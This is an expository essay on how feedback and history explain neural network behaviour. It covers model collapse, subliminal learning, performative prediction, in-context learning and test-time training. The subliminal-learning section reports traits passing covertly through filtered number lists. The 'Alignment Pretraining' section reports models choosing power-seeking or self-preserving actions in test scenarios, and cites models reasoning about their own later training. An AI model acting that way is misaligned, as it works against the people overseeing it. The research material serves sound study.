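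Training on a fixed correct answer, by contrast, makes the largest correction when the model is most wrong. If the better response is the labelled answer and the loss is the negative logarithm of its probability π, training pushes that response's number up at a rate of 1 − π, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

Both policies had the same rewards, so the rewards can't explain why only one of them learned the better response in 500 steps. The explanation has to include what each policy was already likely to do. The circuits responsible sometimes matter too. If one component handles a thousand similar prompts, a single lucky response to one of them could improve the policy on all of them, whereas a policy with separate components would need many such responses.

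### Models trained on earlier models' text

The effect of training each model on its predecessor's output shows up even without a neural network. Take a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), draw n numbers from it, and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. Then draw n numbers from the new curve and repeat. Each round multiplies the expected variance by

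1 − 1/n

because the fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, and the sample is always at least as tightly packed around that as around the true mean. With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the expected variance, and after 100 rounds about 37% of it remains. A few lucky chains pull this average up. In a typical chain, only about 13% remains.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the standard deviation shrinks towards zero over roughly n rounds. It also finds that a model that learns only how often each word occurs loses a word after a time roughly proportional to the word's count in the original text. A new text of the same length has a 37% chance of omitting a word that occurred once, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of omitting one that occurred ten times. Once a word is missing from the training text, the model never produces it again.

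In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that neural networks deteriorate in a similar way, which they called model collapse. Their experiments included language models and image generators. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises their finding that the rare parts of the original distribution disappear and what later models learn drifts towards a degenerate approximation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier version of the *Nature* paper kept the amount of data constant and took each new dataset entirely from the previous model.

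Gerstgrasser and colleagues doubted that this resembles the web, where new text joins the old instead of replacing it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. In each round they trained a model from new random weights and had it generate as much text as the original collection held. They then either replaced the old data with the new or added the new to the old.

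When newly generated stories replaced the earlier data each round, the loss on held-out stories rose from round to round, and by the eighth round a model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers added the new stories to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. This also gave the models more data to learn from, so the researchers ran a control with growing datasets written entirely by models. The loss still rose, though more slowly than with replacement, which suggests that the original stories mattered and not just the quantity of text.

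They also proved a result for linear regression. If c is the test error of the first model, the error after n rounds is

replacing the data: c × n

accumulating the data: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. Accumulation keeps the error smaller because the data added in round i make up only 1/i of the dataset at that point, so their random errors add only c/i² to the model's squared error.

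A model can still get worse even if its error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained one type of image generator on photographs of faces, its error rose even when generated images were added to the earlier data, though much more slowly than when they replaced it, and later generators no longer produced details such as glasses.

*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that numerous studies have since found that errors stay bounded when developers keep the original data and add to them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an analysis with a seemingly stricter condition, that real data must remain a non-negligible share of the total, whereas the share of original data shrinks every round in the accumulation experiments. The finding that models deteriorate when each trains only on its predecessor's output therefore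 still stands, but models trained on the web need not deteriorate this way.

The replacement and accumulation runs had the same objective, so the objective doesn't explain why only some of the models wrote nonsense. Earlier models' sampling errors, combined with the researchers' decision about whether to keep the original stories, explain the difference.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

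In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train another copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before this training.

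Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They also had a theoretical explanation, which *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss.

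A model with two weights shows why. Its output is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the teacher and student both start with each weight at 1. The input (1, 0) stands for the question about animals, and (1, 1) stands for a list of numbers. Training on the animal question raises the teacher's θ₁ to 2. The student then trains to match the teacher on the list of numbers, for which the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 2. With squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises both of the student's weights to 1.2. This raises its answer to the animal question from 1 to 1.2, although it never trained on that question.

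Training on the input (−1, 1) also raises θ₁ to 1.2, even though the teacher's output of −1 is lower than the student's 0. A student with different starting weights may not move toward the teacher on the animal question. If its weights are 1 and 3, it outputs 4 for the input (1, 1), and training it to match the teacher's output of 3 lowers both weights. Its answer to the animal question then falls to 0.8, further from the teacher's 2.

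Researchers also want to know which parts of the data have this effect in a language model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises several proposals. According to one, the transfer depends mostly on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. According to another, the model's weights link certain words and numbers, so anything that makes "owl" more probable also makes "087" more probable, and vice versa. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's, such as a preference for a similar colour.

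Nief and colleagues argue that the whole effect is a by-product of LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how complicated a change it can make. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a user's message. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty system prompt.

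Their title now seems too sweeping. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, when they trained all its weights with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Both results may be right for the models tested.

Tang and colleagues also found transfer between different models, which the theorem about shared weights does not cover, but the effect was usually small. To exclude chance, they counted the students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining text in a different order, 19% passed, with a median increase among them of 0.8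 points.

Some of the signal is less hidden than the name "subliminal" suggests, because it lies in how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that preserved only these frequencies. Students of Pythia models still acquired 40 to 92% of the original effect, but students of the larger OLMo models acquired only 5 to 36%, so the arrangement of the numbers seems to matter more for them.

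Vo and colleagues followed a trait through ten generations. They trained teachers to favour owls, and each later generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only on numbers from the previous generation. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of their answers and the tenth generation in 21.1%, while the untreated model never did so in 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, and the researchers chose two of the three teachers because unusually many of their answers passed the numbers-only filter. Another teacher favoured owls just as strongly but mostly answered with words, so few of its answers passed, and its students did not acquire the trait.

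With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted toward the teachers' activations. Vo and colleagues subtracted the untreated model's activations from these students' activations, then added the difference to the untreated model's activations as it ran. The untreated model then mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers, also with an empty system prompt.

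Someone who read every list of numbers these students trained on would find nothing about owls. A satisfying explanation of why training on those numbers produced a preference for owls therefore has to describe how the shared model connects the two. This example supports studying mechanisms more strongly than the two-response example, where it was enough to know how often the policy gave each response.

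### Text about AI as training data

The web also contains a lot of text *about* AI, including science fiction and research on how AI systems might deceive people. In 2025 Turner used the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the possibility that training models on descriptions of badly behaved AI will make them behave badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this possibility in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch.

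The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had removed most discussion of AI, using a list of terms. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, written by other language models, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and acted badly (for one model) or well (for the other). They then asked each model to choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, where one action served its own power or survival at the expense of what people wanted. They based the artificial documents on scenarios from articles and kept the scenarios from textbooks as a separate test. The table gives the percentage of bad choices.

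| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook column is the better test, because the models had not read artificial documents about those scenarios. Adding good examples still made a large difference on those scenarios, but adding bad ones made none. So the evidence is weak that extra stories of bad behaviour are harmful, though the filtered model's results suggest that the discussion of AI already on the web does some harm.

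The benefit of good examples persisted after further training on conversations and preferences. When Tice and colleagues then instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly in 9% of the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model with bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one, and the researchers could only guess why. They trained each version only once, and they tested the models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than acting well in a long task.

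The experiment covers half of a feedback loop, the effect of text about AI on a model's behaviour. The other half occurs when people publish accounts of how a model behaved and developers train its successor on them. Tice and colleagues did not test whether that happens, since their documents described imaginary systems. They cite research in which models reasoned about how their outputs would affect their later training.

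### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, use the term "performative" for predictions that influence the outcome they are about. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with weights θ. A model is at a stable point, θ*, if retraining it on the data it gives rise to would return the same model:

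θ* = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ*)

One of their examples, a biased coin, can be adapted to the bank. Suppose a group of applicants would default 70% of the time if the bank predicted 50% for everyone, and each percentage point above that prediction raises the default rate by a quarter of a point. The first model learns to predict 70%. The bank acts on it, and defaults rise to 75%. The next model predicts 75%, and defaults rise to 76.25%. The predictions settle at about 76.7%, where they match the actual rate.

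Another model can have a lower loss than the one at the stable point. Suppose a second group mirrors the first, with a default rate of 30% instead of 70%. If the bank predicted 90% for the first group and 10% for the second, the actual rates would be 80% and 20%. The predictions would be wrong, but they would make outcomes so much easier to predict that the average squared error would fall from 0.179 to 0.170. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this solution, because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Reinforcement learning could find it, because its slope includes the effect of a policy change on what happens next.

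Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives that condition and adds that convergence isn't guaranteed if any one of its assumptions is dropped. Some systems have no stable point. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens whenever the model predicts less than 50% and doesn't happen otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0% and 100% forever.

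*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that retraining can reach different stable points from different starting conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases where the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the best model. The convergence theorem requires a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which large neural networks do not have, so we can't use it to predict whether retraining a language model on data from a world it has changed will converge.

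Someone with only the bank's latest records would see a default rate of 76.7% and a model that predicts it correctly. "The model learned the true rate" would correctly explain the prediction, but not why the default rate is 76.7%. To find out how much of that rate earlier models had caused, the bank could offer some applicants interest rates that did not depend on the model.

### The objection that nothing runs in a circle

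A defender of Mayr can reply that these loops disappear once we put dates on them. If θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ are successive sets of weights, and D₀ and D₁ are the data that the first two helped to produce, then

θ₀ → D₀ → θ₁ → D₁ → θ₂

Every arrow points forward in time, and no set of weights causes itself.

This is correct, but it is equally true of peahens and earthworms, and the definition of reciprocal causation already allows for a delay. The argument that the way θ₁ works belongs in the explanation of θ₂ doesn't require a literal circle. In reinforcement learning, θ₂ may follow θ₁ by only a few seconds.

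The dated diagram suggests a better defence. If each model starts from new random weights and trains only on data from its predecessor,

P(θ₂ | D₁, θ₁, θ₀) = P(θ₂ | D₁)

so the data screen off the earlier networks. A researcher who has saved D₁ can train on it again without knowing what wrote it. The same applies to reinforcement learning if the researcher saves the initial weights, every response and its score, because replaying them in order produces the same updates. It seems that "why these weights?" still has an answer that never mentions how a network works.

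That answer is adequate for some contrasts but not for others. Suppose the researcher asks whether the two-response policy learned the better response because that response earned a reward of 1 rather than 0.6. If the dataset were fixed, they could change the objective and retrain on the same data. But a different reward would have changed this policy, and the changed policy would have produced different responses, which the saved record does not contain. The researcher therefore has to run the policy under the new reward or know how it would have responded. Similarly, the bank's saved records can't show how applicants would have behaved under another model.

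Feedback therefore leaves the two questions distinct, but it often removes the possibility of answering "why" without knowing what an earlier network did. In the case of the owls, a good answer also needs some account of how it did it. The dependence does not run the other way, because a network's fixed weights still screen off its history. Dickins and Barton's reply to Laland, that things must be distinct before they can interact, applies here as well, though it doesn't make the two answers independent. (If a model's weights change while people are using it, it is harder to say when one network ends and the next begins.)

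### Where the likeness to niche construction fails

Text on the web resembles the earthworms' soil in that it can outlast the model that wrote it and affect other models as well as direct successors. Laland and colleagues point out that the changes organisms make to their surroundings can likewise drive evolution in other species.

But soil affects the evolution of earthworms by changing which worms leave more offspring, whereas a model's successor learns to reproduce the model's text itself. In the owl experiments, that text transmitted a trait directly. This is closer to inheritance or teaching than to niche construction. The narrower curves in the Gaussian example resulted from repeated sampling, not selection, so they are more like the effects of genetic drift.

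Unlike earthworms, which have no store of unworked soil to return to, developers can also undo the change by keeping the original data, filtering out model-written text, or starting again from an old collection. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original data was enough to prevent language models from deteriorating.

In reinforcement learning, the comparison is even weaker. The trainer can discard each batch of responses after the update, so the lasting effect is on the weights, not on any environment. A closer parallel is a musician who practises a piece and gets better at some passages than others.

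The bank's model comes closest to niche construction, because it changes borrowers' lives and not just a body of text. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that the data depend only on the bank's current model, which rules out the kind of ecological inheritance in which changes build up over generations. Selection would also require rival models. If many banks used different models, and copied the ones that did best among borrowers whom earlier models had affected, the comparison with earthworms would be much closer.

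## Learning within a prompt

A network's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, but its behaviour can still change during a conversation. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "hot: cold", "tall: short" and "early:". A language model will probably continue with "late". If the first two lines are instead "hot: chaud" and "tall: grand", the same model will probably continue with the French for "early". In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

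The examples help to explain why the model answered "late", but it is unclear whether they belong to the proximate or the ultimate explanation. If developers had trained the model on thousands of pairs of opposites, the pairs would be part of the ultimate explanation, because they would help explain why the model has the weights it has. In a prompt, the pairs are part of the input x and act during a single run, so they seem to belong to the proximate explanation. The same examples, with much the same effect, therefore appear to fall on both sides of Mayr's distinction. How serious a problem this is depends partly on what the network does with the examples.

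### Copying what came next

The best-understood mechanism is the induction head, already familiar from Yin and Steinhardt's experiments. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how it works together with an attention head in an earlier layer. One of their texts is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" several times. If we treat "Dursley" as a single token, the steps are:

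1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it, so the activations at "Dursley" now record that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. When the text reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head looks for positions where the previous token was "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. It copies "Dursley" forward, which makes that token more probable as the next one.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training, but it can also cause errors. After induction heads formed, Olsson and colleagues' models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

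They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. One-layer models, which have no second layer to use what the first has copied, barely improved. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could match a token with its predecessor, one-layer models improved as well.

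Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues mainly had evidence that the heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved, and they acknowledged that some other change might have caused both.

Later experiments on larger models suggest that the answer depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling every induction head while models predicted artificial sequences reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance and made a model with 3 billion much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads did little harm. Yin and Steinhardt found that function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for tasks demonstrated by examples. These findings are compatible. Copying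 helps when a pattern recurs, but a model can't copy "late" from the prompt about opposites because the word isn't there.

### A gradient step in a forward pass

Attention can also act much more like training. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that one layer of linear attention can reproduce the effect of a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. Linear attention leaves out softmax, the step that ordinarily turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1.

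Suppose the prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the input 3. We could fit a model with one weight, y = wx, to the examples by lowering half the average squared error:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w x_i − y_i)²

Here N is the number of examples. With a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.4, one step gives

w = 0 − 0.4 × ½ × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = 2

so the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

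A linear attention layer can reach the same prediction without calculating w. It multiplies the new input by the input of each example, which gives scores of 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6. It then multiplies each example's output by its score and adds up the results:

2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30

Finally, it multiplies the total by 0.2, the learning rate divided by N, and gets 6. The layer's weights specify these operations and the factor of 0.2, but not the doubling rule. If the examples were (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same layer would predict 9.

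Attention can implement gradient descent, but that doesn't show that trained networks use it this way. To find out, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of newly generated problems, each with ten examples, and compared its predictions with those of gradient descent on 10,000 other problems. The predictions agreed almost perfectly. After correcting for differences of scale, the researchers could also average the trained weights with weights they had constructed by hand, and the loss stayed the same.

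The trained layer also failed where gradient descent failed, and its errors grew in the same way when the inputs were larger than those in training. In the example above, a rate of 0.4 happens to suit the inputs 1 and 2. With the points (1, 2) and (3, 6), which lie on the same line, one step overshoots to a weight of 4 and predicts 12 instead of 6 for an input of 3. The shared failures are good evidence that the layer uses gradient descent's method, because a different method could match it on ordinary problems without making the same mistakes on unusual ones.

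Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues later proved that the best possible weights for this kind of problem carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which the step size can differ between directions. Von Oswald and colleagues found a looser match when the networks used ordinary softmax attention, and they expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

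### What language models do with examples

A different account treats in-context learning as inference about which task the prompt contains. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one subject or style, so a model that predicts its next word well must work out what kind of document it is. Given a prompt full of examples, the model uses the same ability to infer what they have in common. If c is a possible task, the probability of an output y is

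P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c) P(c | x)

For instance, suppose a model has met squaring four times as often as doubling. The prompt "2: 4" fits both equally well, so squaring keeps a probability of 80%. Now add "3: 6", and suppose that this line has a probability of 0.9 under doubling but only 0.05 under squaring, which would require a mistake. The probability of doubling rises from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

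and the model's most likely answer for 5 changes from 25 to 10. On this account, the examples select an ability the model already had from pretraining.

Xie and colleagues trained networks on a small artificial dataset. The networks showed in-context learning, which depended on the order of the examples, and they sometimes did better with no examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

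The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Bayesian account mainly concerns which answers a model gives, while the gradient account concerns the steps by which it reaches them. A network could use gradient steps to approximate a Bayesian answer, or it could reach the same answer in another way, just as the Clock and Pizza networks do addition by different methods.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the gradient account has hardly any support in real language models. Some transformer weights can carry out gradient descent, but that doesn't show that pretraining on ordinary text produces such weights. Von Oswald and colleagues had trained their networks specifically to solve regression problems from examples.

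Much of Shen and colleagues' argument is about the order of the examples. In the calculation above, swapping (1, 2) and (2, 4) leaves the total at 30. But when they gave LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the same eight news-classification examples in ten orders, its output probabilities varied. They also point out that the hand-made construction needs more than 99.99% of the entries in two of its weight matrices to be zero, while LLaMa's matrices are much less sparse.

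The argument from sparse weights is weak, since von Oswald and colleagues note that many different weights would compute the same thing. The argument from order is better, but on its own it excludes only methods that treat the examples as one batch, because a method that updates after every example also depends on their order. Shen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning LLaMa on the examples changed its output probabilities differently than putting them in the prompt did. They conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis. Language models probably don't simply run the gradient step above, though some of their components may do something similar.

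### Why training produces the ability

Language models can learn from examples in a prompt, although pretraining only rewards them for predicting the next token. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of this ability in the training data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Their network received eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth drawing whose label it had to predict.

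Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by storing the labels in its weights. In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call "bursty", the character in the ninth drawing also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could instead find the matching character and copy its label. To test whether it did this, they showed it two unfamiliar characters, randomly labelled 0 and 1. Stored labels were useless in this test, and guessing would be right half the time.

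Training on a larger share of bursty sequences produced more in-context learning and weaker memory for the stored labels. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 and varying the drawings of each character more had the same effects. The network also learned more in context when a character could have different labels in different sequences. Each of these changes makes stored labels harder to rely on or the context easier to rely on.

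In most runs the network had one ability at the expense of the other. It had both when the second most common character appeared half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow this pattern. With characters distributed this way, the network stored labels for common characters and used the context for new ones.

Architecture also mattered. Chan and colleagues found no in-context learning in recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, even when these had as many weights as the transformers and were trained on the same data. But Xie and colleagues found it in a type of recurrent network trained on their artificial text, so recurrent networks can learn in context on at least some tasks.

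Further training can also remove in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated one of Chan and colleagues' set-ups with only bursty sequences, but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. In-context learning rose and then faded, and the network came to rely on labels stored in its weights. The training loss kept falling throughout, although copying labels from the context would have solved every training sequence. Adding layers did not prevent the decline. Training on more characters slowed it, and a penalty on large weights seemed to eliminate it.

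This is roughly the reverse of grokking, although the loss falls in both cases. The results do not show that large language models lose the ability to learn in context. In Olsson and colleagues' language models, the measure of in-context learning stayed roughly constant from 5 billion tokens to the end of training.

### Two strategies that share a layer

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined the decline of in-context learning in a network with only two attention layers. Each sequence contained two labelled drawings of characters and a third to classify. The training set had 12,800 characters, counting rotated and mirrored versions.

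They found that a hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network chose between the two labels in the prompt, but picked the one it had associated with the character in training. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and character Y had 25, and a test sequence swaps them. When asked about X, a network that learns from context answers 25, while one that uses the hybrid answers 24. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted toward the hybrid.

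The researchers then combined layers from different checkpoints. They kept the second layer as it was at the end of training and took the first from successive checkpoints. The combined network reproduced nearly the whole history after the initial jump, so the second layer's function had hardly changed. The first layer's heads, however, had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Someone who recognised the heads in the final second layer as induction heads might wrongly conclude that the network still learned from context. Examining the first layer as well would correct the mistake, so the present weights are enough to show how this network works.

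The history still helps explain why in-context learning appeared at all. Singh and colleagues found that it could not emerge quickly by itself and relied on second-layer heads that were also developing for the slower hybrid strategy. They call this combination of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition". In-context learning persisted when the prompt contained the same drawing as the question, rather than another drawing of the same character.

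Other researchers explain the decline without tracing circuits. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes a network as mixing a memorising predictor with a generalising one, in proportions that depend on how well each fits the data and how complex it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* attributes the outcome to timing, with in-context learning prevailing if its circuit becomes useful before the network has memorised its training tasks.

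*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) derives the same rise and fall of in-context learning for models whose features are fixed in advance. Training changes only how those features are combined, so no circuits can form. Competition between circuits is therefore not necessary for in-context learning to fade. But as with Loeb's tadpoles, the same result can have more than one cause, and competition may still have been the cause in the two-layer network, where the researchers changed the layers and observed the effect.

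### One timescale or several

Someone could argue that in-context learning removes the distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. We can say that the layer that output 6 multiplied and added certain numbers, which sounds proximate. We can also say that it output 6 because doubling fits the examples, much as we explain a trained network's weights by saying that they fit its training data. Both statements describe the same events in one forward pass.

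Engineers can also move the effect of a prompt into the weights. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) describes a method called context distillation, which trains a model without the prompt to match the outputs it gives with the prompt. The examples in the prompt then become a cause of the weights instead of part of the input. If storing an example elsewhere is enough to change it from a proximate cause to an ultimate one, the distinction may seem to be about storage rather than explanation.

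The alternative is to say that "proximate" and "ultimate" are relative to a chosen behaviour and a chosen timescale. Let S be the activations that the examples leave behind once the model has read them. When the new input q arrives, the examples can affect the answer only through S, so

P(y | q, S, θ, examples) = P(y | q, S, θ)

The screening-off equation also applies here, on a shorter timescale. In the small calculation, the layer's prediction depends on the examples only through their number and the sum of each input times its output, 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. The examples (2, 1) and (2, 4) also give 10, so they lead to the same prediction of 6, even though the first doesn't fit doubling.

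We can therefore explain how S turns 3 into 6, how the examples produced S, and why training produced weights that use examples in this way. The examples are a historical cause of S but a present input to the whole run, so whether they count as a proximate or ultimate cause depends on which behaviour we are explaining. Haddad similarly found that biologists' explanations differ in timescale and level of detail.

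Contrastive questions make this easier to see. If we ask why the model answered "late" rather than a French word, the difference must lie in the examples, because the weights were the same for both prompts. Chan and colleagues compared networks that use the examples in their prompts with networks that ignore them, and found that how often characters recurred in the training data explained the difference.

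If this defence lets any earlier event count as ultimate relative to some later state, the term may mean no more than "historical". Mayr meant something narrower, mostly natural selection, which shapes organisms according to how well they survive and reproduce. Training similarly shapes weights according to the loss. A gradient step on the examples in a prompt also depends on an error, so it resembles training on a small scale. An induction head, however, copies what followed the same token earlier in the prompt without measuring any error, so it is more like a lookup. The argument for collapse is therefore most persuasive if language models run gradient descent on their prompts, but Shen and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether they simply do so.

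### Mayr's gosling

Mayr's 1961 account already included learning, which he illustrated by comparing two young birds. A cowbird inherits a specific image of its own kind. It grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow, but as soon as it is independent it seeks out other cowbirds, which it has never seen. A gosling inherits only the capacity to acquire such an image. It accepts the first moving object it meets after hatching as its parent, preferably one that also calls, and becomes "imprinted" on it.

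Mayr called programs like the gosling's "open". He thought the inherited program still specified what an animal could learn, at what age, and how long the memory would last. He also thought selection would favour a program that allowed suitable learning.

A gosling that follows a farmer rather than a goose does so because the farmer appeared at the right moment. This cause is proximate, even though it lies in the bird's past, because it acted during the bird's own life and not on the evolution of imprinting. The ultimate cause is selection among the bird's ancestors, which explains why goslings imprint at all. The same distinction applies to a network that learns from its prompt, with the end of training separating ultimate causes from proximate ones. The examples in the prompt are a proximate cause of what the network computes, and the statistics of the training data are part of the ultimate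 cause of its ability to learn from them.

Unlike imprinting, which outlasts the encounter that caused it, in-context learning does not carry over to the next conversation. A language model starts each conversation with the same weights and no trace of the last one, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens to a loss of long-term memory. Mayr's distinction is easy to apply in this ordinary case because developers can always return to the state in which training left the model, but it is harder to apply to systems that keep what they learn.

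### Weights that change during use

In test-time training, some of a network's weights change while it processes an input. *Select-TTT* (2026) traces the method to computer vision, where it helped networks adapt to images unlike those in their training data. Language models can train on the prompt itself, because each token is the correct answer to a prediction from the tokens before it. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) updates some of the weights this way before the model begins its reply.

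The weights that change are called fast weights. *MoNe* (2026) processes a long text in segments and updates its fast weights after each:

W₀ → W₁ → … → W_S

It then answers questions with the last set, while the rest of the network stays frozen. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and Peking University, adds fast weights to existing language models and reports that this improves the results of a model with 4 billion weights on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) trains models of up to 1.3 billion weights from scratch. These models kept over 90% accuracy at finding a passkey hidden in a text eight times as long as those they were trained on.

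Use does not necessarily become training when the weights change. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* cites proofs that some forms of test-time training, which changes weights during use, are a kind of learned linear attention. In the worked example, one system might store the weight 2 and multiply it by 3, while another might compute 0.2 × 30 from the examples. Both answer 6, but only the first has changed a weight. Whether a number counts as a weight or an activation is therefore a poor test of whether the proximate–ultimate distinction holds.

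It matters more whether the rule for learning changes. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes systems in which this rule stays fixed during use, as it does in the gosling. Their fast state adapts to each text, but the slow weights that determine how it adapts do not change.

Some systems keep what they have learned in notes outside the network. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) that save lessons from corrections and from feedback on whether they succeeded. With its weights frozen, an agent built on the model Mistral Large succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in an unchanging store. Altogether, the agents solved 22 of 84 tasks they had previously failed.

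Notes don't always replace training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares several ways of keeping a model up to date with new subjects and changing facts. Methods that revise the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later tasks. Continued reinforcement learning worked best when facts changed, though unreliable rewards could disrupt it.

Developers also have reasons to keep the weights fixed between releases. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a model in use is that it loses its certification, because its test results and safety reviews apply to one set of weights. *RADE* (2026) recommends infrequent weight updates, with tests before and after to check for lost abilities. The separation between training and use is thus partly the developers' choice, and they could change it.

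### Speed, persistence and feedback

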